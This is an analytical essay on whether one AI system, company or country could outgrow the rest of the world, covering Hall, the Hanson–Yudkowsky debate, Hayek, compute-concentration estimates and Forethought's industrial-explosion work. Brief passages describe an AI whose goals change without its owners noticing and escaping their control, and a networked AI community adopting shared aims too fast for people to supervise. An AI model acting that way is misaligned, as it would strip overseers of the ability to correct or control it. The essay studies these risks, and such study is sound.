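In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He starts with reasons for doubt. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, so people may have a limit too. Programmers had tried for half a century to write programs that improve themselves, and the most promising ones, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, made good progress and then stalled. Hall also raises a theoretical worry that a program learns quickly only by making strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions limit what it can learn.

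Hall responds to these doubts by pointing to science. Each scientist has a slow memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community keeps learning, and nobody has found an upper bound on what it can learn. It has even replaced ideas that seem built into the human mind, such as the idea that the ground stands still. Hall argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community.

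This is a good argument that a machine could match humanity's ability to learn, provided that AI reaches the human level. To exceed people who keep all their other tools, a system also needs more of everything else that matters, such as chips, factories and laboratories. No law of nature prevents one actor from having most of these, so the answer to the first question is probably yes.

Hall also predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would do the same work a thousand times as fast as a person, and could read a book in a second. That assumes computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every 2.5 years, as it has recently, hardware alone would give a factor of 16, and better software would have to supply the rest.

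### Self-improvement and trade

Hall became one of the main sceptics about a single system pulling ahead. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), he imagined one AI as capable as one person and asked how it should spend its time. He estimated that 30,000 people in the United States worked in fields related to cognitive science, and assumed that together they improved their models of intelligence at the speed of Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double in power every year or two. By his figures, each person contributed about 0.002 per cent a year, and an AI working full-time on improving itself would do no better. Hall concluded that the AI should get a job as an accountant and use its salary to buy better hardware every year.

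This logic would still apply as the AI grew. It might become better at designing chips, but so would Intel, which could use the same kind of AI, and buying from Intel would still be cheaper. Hall found that his conclusion held even if the AI spent all its time on itself and 300 researchers could do the work of his 30,000. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states more generally that self-improvement leads to a single dominant AI only if it is the fastest route to better AI, and in particular faster than improving through trade.

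Hall's argument is weakest in assuming that the system starts as a single copy. A large developer in the late 2020s could plausibly start with ten million copies, more than 300 times the total number of researchers in his example. Doing its own software research is no longer hopeless for such a developer. But the copies would still need chips, and they would have no factory to make them in. Hall's argument is therefore much weaker for software but only slightly weaker for hardware.

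Trade also doesn't stop one partner from outgrowing the others. A system that sells its work at a high price and reinvests the profit can increase its share of the world's resources while its customers get richer too. Hall shows that isolation is expensive, but not that a system couldn't come to dominate by trading. However, a system that buys its chips from humans depends on them for as long as they can refuse to sell.

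Naam made a related argument in 2010, which Vinding quotes at length, using Intel as an example. Intel's engineers design new chips on computers that run on its previous chips. Faster chips allow more detailed simulations and let the design software do more of the work, so Intel's products improve its ability to make new ones. Yet Intel was growing more slowly in percentage terms than when it was small, and so was Google. Naam inferred that positive feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth, because negative feedback eventually slows it. Vinding adds that even such companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely.

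When Hall's essay appeared, Yudkowsky answered this kind of example in a comment that referred readers to his own writing on what is and isn't "strongly recursive." In a strongly recursive process, whatever does the designing is also what improves. Intel's feedback is weak in this sense because most of it passes through human engineers, whose brains don't get faster when the chips do. The distinction is sound, so Intel's history doesn't show how fast a fully automated Intel would grow.

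It doesn't fully answer Naam's point about size, since companies also slow down when they run out of customers, suppliers or good ideas. But size doesn't always slow growth at once. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew tenfold in 2025, the fastest growth on record for a company that large, and then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic grew by selling its AI to others, as Hall would have advised.

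Hall did think that AIs could overtake humanity, though not as one system. In an example he called "fanciful", 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do their jobs. They resign, and the money for their salaries goes to renting servers for 30,000 copies of it. The price of computing falls in line with Moore's law, and the software improves equally fast. A decade later, the copies do the work of about 5 billion people. Their capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, which Hall rounds to "approximately 300%".

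He considered this an upper bound because most technologies improve quickly and then level off, and because processors, memory and communication links improve at different rates, so the slowest holds back the rest. The result is also a community of AIs, each of which does best by cooperating and trading with others, and the example doesn't give them a common goal.

AIs that start without shared aims might acquire them later. Hall, quoted by Sotala, warns that a "cultural revolution" could spread through a networked AI community in minutes, too fast for people to supervise. If every AI adopted the same aims and kept them, the community would become one system even though no single AI had outgrown the others. Hall doesn't say how likely this is. It could happen more easily if most of the AIs ran the same model than if they came from competing companies.

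### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could pull ahead of the whole world. Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools improve each other. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. These relations can form loops. For example, computers help engineers design better chips, which make better computers.

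Such loops run throughout the economy. They have made the whole economy grow, but have rarely let the owner of one loop outgrow everyone else. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives a reason. A tractor or a building can have thousands of parts, each dependent on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular improvement in one part usually improves the whole only slightly. Each further improvement to that part is worth less.

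Hanson has since argued that an AI could pull well ahead of its rivals only if it found a method of self-improvement that was far faster than any earlier one, that worked across a very wide range of tasks, and that its owners could keep secret for long enough. He says that large advances, general advances and well-kept secrets of this importance are each rare, and that an advance with all three properties must be rarer still. In his scenario, the AI would also have to become an agent whose goals changed radically without its owners noticing. He puts the probability of the full scenario at much less than 1 per cent.

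That figure covers only an AI that escapes its owners' control. It is too low for the question here, because a system could also outgrow everyone else while doing what its owners wanted. The three rare properties aren't independent either. A discovery that made an AI much better at research could help it improve in many fields, which would make the advance both large and general. Secrecy would be the hardest requirement for a project to meet.

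Yudkowsky thought that past growth rates were a poor guide because small changes can have enormous effects near a threshold. One of his examples was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. As the physicists added layers of uranium and graphite, the chain reaction kept dying out. Then one more layer made each generation of neutrons slightly larger than the last, and the reaction sustained itself. Similarly, an AI that speeds up its own improvement only a little might look unimpressive until it crosses the point where each improvement leads to a larger one.

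The comparison explains how a sudden change is possible, but not why only one project would benefit. If several companies are close to the same threshold, they may all cross it within a few months. Whether the first company pulls far ahead then depends on how fast its AI improves after that and how soon the others follow.

Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution, in which one species became far more capable than all the others. He later argued that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains must lie in their algorithms, because evolution could have produced a brain four times the size much sooner if size had been enough. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work on primates suggests that food was a serious obstacle to larger brains. Large apes already spend over eight hours a day finding and eating food, and a larger brain needs more. Joseph Henrich's evidence that people owe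 their success mainly to passing on knowledge also weakens Yudkowsky's argument.

Chimpanzees could not copy or buy whatever gave humans their advantage, but AI companies can do so with a rival's advantage by hiring each other's staff, reading each other's papers and buying chips from the same suppliers. The human example would be a close parallel only if the leading system had something that its rivals couldn't obtain.

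The history of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, supports Yudkowsky on how general one idea in AI can be and Hanson on how hard it is for one owner to keep the benefit. The transformer was a large and general advance, of a kind Hanson considers rare, and developers now use it for pictures, biology and robotics as well as text. But researchers at Google published it in 2017, and another company, OpenAI, made the best-known product from it.

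Later discoveries may spread more slowly. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that when AIs do all the research, no person will know the important secrets, so rivals will have no staff to poach and no human spies to bribe. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is plausible for algorithms, but it applies much less to physical products, which a buyer can take apart, or to AI that a company sells, because rivals can train their own models on its answers.

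### Knowledge that is spread among people

The oldest argument against one mind running everything comes from economics. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could have that information. Much of it is about particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty, and the people who know it often can't explain it or pass it on in time, so Hayek concluded that they should make the decisions themselves.

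Vinding extends this argument to AI with his case about undocumented know-how, and Sotala answered that machines could learn most of it as patterns. Sotala's best example is that DeepMind's AI made power use about 15 per cent more efficient in Google's data centres, which engineers had already optimised carefully. Demis Hassabis added that the system could identify where it lacked information, so it might request more sensors. At the time, however, such systems needed around 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task, and not every job produces that many.

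*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models the dispute as a company with a headquarters and local managers. If only a manager can have the local knowledge, the company does better when that manager owns the shop and its equipment, as Hayek would expect. If AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, central ownership may be better because headquarters can coordinate the shops.

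The model also limits how many shops headquarters can handle. Let N be the number of shops and K the number that headquarters can keep track of. Let λ be the number of times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the shops, and α the fraction of the value of that effort that the manager could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

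λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 shops and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 12 times as valuable if headquarters can keep track of only ten shops. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for local control can depend on the limited attention of the people at headquarters.

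Some companies centralised long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers now decide what each shop stocks. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third.

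The same technology can also help small firms. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters has much of the know-how about marketing and supply chains, while the manual already spells out how to run a branch. AI could give branch owners that know-how and let them leave the franchise. AI could also spread quickly to millions of people, as the internet did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, for example where a distant controller would react too slowly or where people want a human judge.

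Both papers are about how far companies will centralise, and a trend towards larger companies can stop long before there is only one. Walmart's computers didn't let it absorb every other retailer, and its competitors bought computers too. Hayek's argument is now a much weaker objection to one system managing a large organisation well, but it remains a serious objection to one system outperforming everyone outside it, because those people have AI as well as their local knowledge.

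### Concentration among AI companies

If one system were already pulling away, the same company should stay in front for longer and longer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Companies may hold the lead for longer than that, because some of these changes could be a company replacing its own model. Even so, it's hard to see a runaway leader in these figures. Open-weight models were also only six or seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking in October 2026.

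The advantage of a seven-month lead depends on the speed of growth. In seven months, the leader's output grows to about 1.5 times its original size if it doubles every year, and to 128 times if it doubles every month. A gap that hardly matters now could therefore matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, although faster AI might also help competitors catch up.

Computing power is less reassuring, because the leading companies' shares of it are growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's about tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of that year.

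A short calculation shows how long one developer would take to get more than half. Suppose it starts with 10 per cent and its computing power grows fourfold a year, while everyone else's grows 2.9-fold. (In the first year, these rates make the world's total triple.) The developer starts with one-ninth as much as the rest of the world, and this ratio grows by a factor of 4/2.9, or about 1.38, every year. It reaches 1 after

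ln 9 / ln(4/2.9) ≈ 6.8 years.

Small changes in the growth rates make a large difference to how long a developer would take to reach half of the world's AI computing power. The table shows the number of years if the developer's own computing power grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth of everyone else's computing power | Starting with 10 per cent | Starting with 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |
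| 2.5-fold | 4.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 2.9-fold | 6.8 years | 4.3 years |
| 3.5-fold | 16.5 years | 10.4 years |
| 4-fold | never | never |

In Epoch AI's own illustration, the world's total computing power instead triples each year. A developer with 10 per cent of it then reaches half in about 5.6 years. It gets there sooner because every chip it adds beyond its share is one that somebody else doesn't get. By the sixth year, everyone else's computing power is growing only about 2.3-fold a year.

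Either way, the developer would need a huge amount of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year for another 6.8 years, OpenAI would need more than 3,000 gigawatts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations today. The rest of the world's chips would need a similar amount.

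Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to slow well before that. They can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but once they have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as chip makers increase production. To keep up fourfold growth at that point, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $32 trillion in 2032, over a quarter of what the world now produces in a year, so AI would first have to speed up economic growth.

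Scarcity already affects prices. The hourly cost of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal increased Anthropic's share of the world's computing power, but it also gave a competitor money for new chips. Greater demand from one company makes it more profitable for others to produce chips.

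Half of the world's computing power would not quite be enough as long as human brains add to the total. At the central estimate for the brain, the developer in the 6.8-year example would need about seven more months to meet the more-than-half condition set out earlier. It would also have to stop using half of its chips for customers. OpenAI used half of its chips that way in 2025, and a developer that kept doing so would have only half of the world's AI chips for its own system even if it owned all of them.

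These calculations don't account for software, and better software could let a system outgrow everyone else with a smaller share of computing power. But the rates are based on only two or three years of data and would have to hold for years. The current trend is therefore poor evidence that one company will get most of the computing power, though it is good evidence that computing power will become more concentrated.

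### Factories, experiments and the race to build them

Economic growth usually preserves the relative size of countries. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth itself speeds up as an economy gets larger. This might happen once AI and robots can do all work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers. Let Y₀ be an economy's output at the start, t the time and k a constant. The paper's simplest equation is

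Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Suppose one economy starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world has 40, and the two don't trade or share technology. When the first has grown tenfold, the other has grown 2.5-fold, so the first has 86 per cent of world output. When the first has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent, without having attacked anyone.

The equation also makes output infinite on a fixed date, so it can't hold for long. Forethought's argument only requires growth to speed up until output doubles every couple of years or faster. The leading country also has to start with more than half of world output if the other countries trade with each other, because they then count as one economy. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought finds it plausible that a lead in AI would raise that share above half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during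 the industrial revolution.

Self-sufficiency would be expensive at first. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Forethought doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also become independent gradually.

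Forethought's strongest objection is that others can copy the leader's technology. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An AI might tell workers in Germany how to build robots with German machines, and the robots and factories would then be in Germany. Banning such sales would cost the leading country a great deal of income. Forethought tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It considers an alliance around the United States the most likely candidate.

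A single company, which Forethought considers in an appendix, is closer to a single AI system than a country is, because a country's people and companies belong on the human side of the comparison. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to use it to build up more physical capital than everyone else has. The world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other productive capital. Forethought supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of it and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in that time, just enough to exceed everyone else's.

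Robots and factories are unlikely to reproduce that fast. *The industrial explosion* argues that people working under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that automated factories using current physical technology could then double about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses a different method, based on government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and similarly finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

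A company with $1 trillion of capital that doubles every year would take 8.6 years to exceed everyone else's $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. If everyone else's capital doubled every two years, the company would need more than 17 years. It would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI for most of that time, in an industry where the lead has usually lasted weeks. Forethought judges that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but that this is unlikely. It later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software first improves explosively, since the resulting AI might design much better factories.

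Better designs would still need testing. A superintelligent engineer may need fewer experiments than a human, but a new material has to survive years of wear and a new chip factory has to work at full scale. Simulation can replace some of these tests, mostly where people already understand the physics well. People outside the system own most of the laboratories and test sites, and what they learn there helps their side too.

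One system might outgrow everyone else by using resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever collected most of the rest would be far richer than everyone on the planet. Forethought calls it unclear but plausible that whoever moves first could take most of these resources. A country with 60 per cent of the world economy might then get nearly all of them. If it got only 60 per cent, its share of the economy would not grow, but the new resources could still make its lead permanent.

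One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help competitors, whereas a government has to stop thousands of firms from making such sales. But a company is much easier to stop, because it would need land, power lines and permits for its factories, and its government would have strong security reasons to intervene before its industry became larger than everyone else's.
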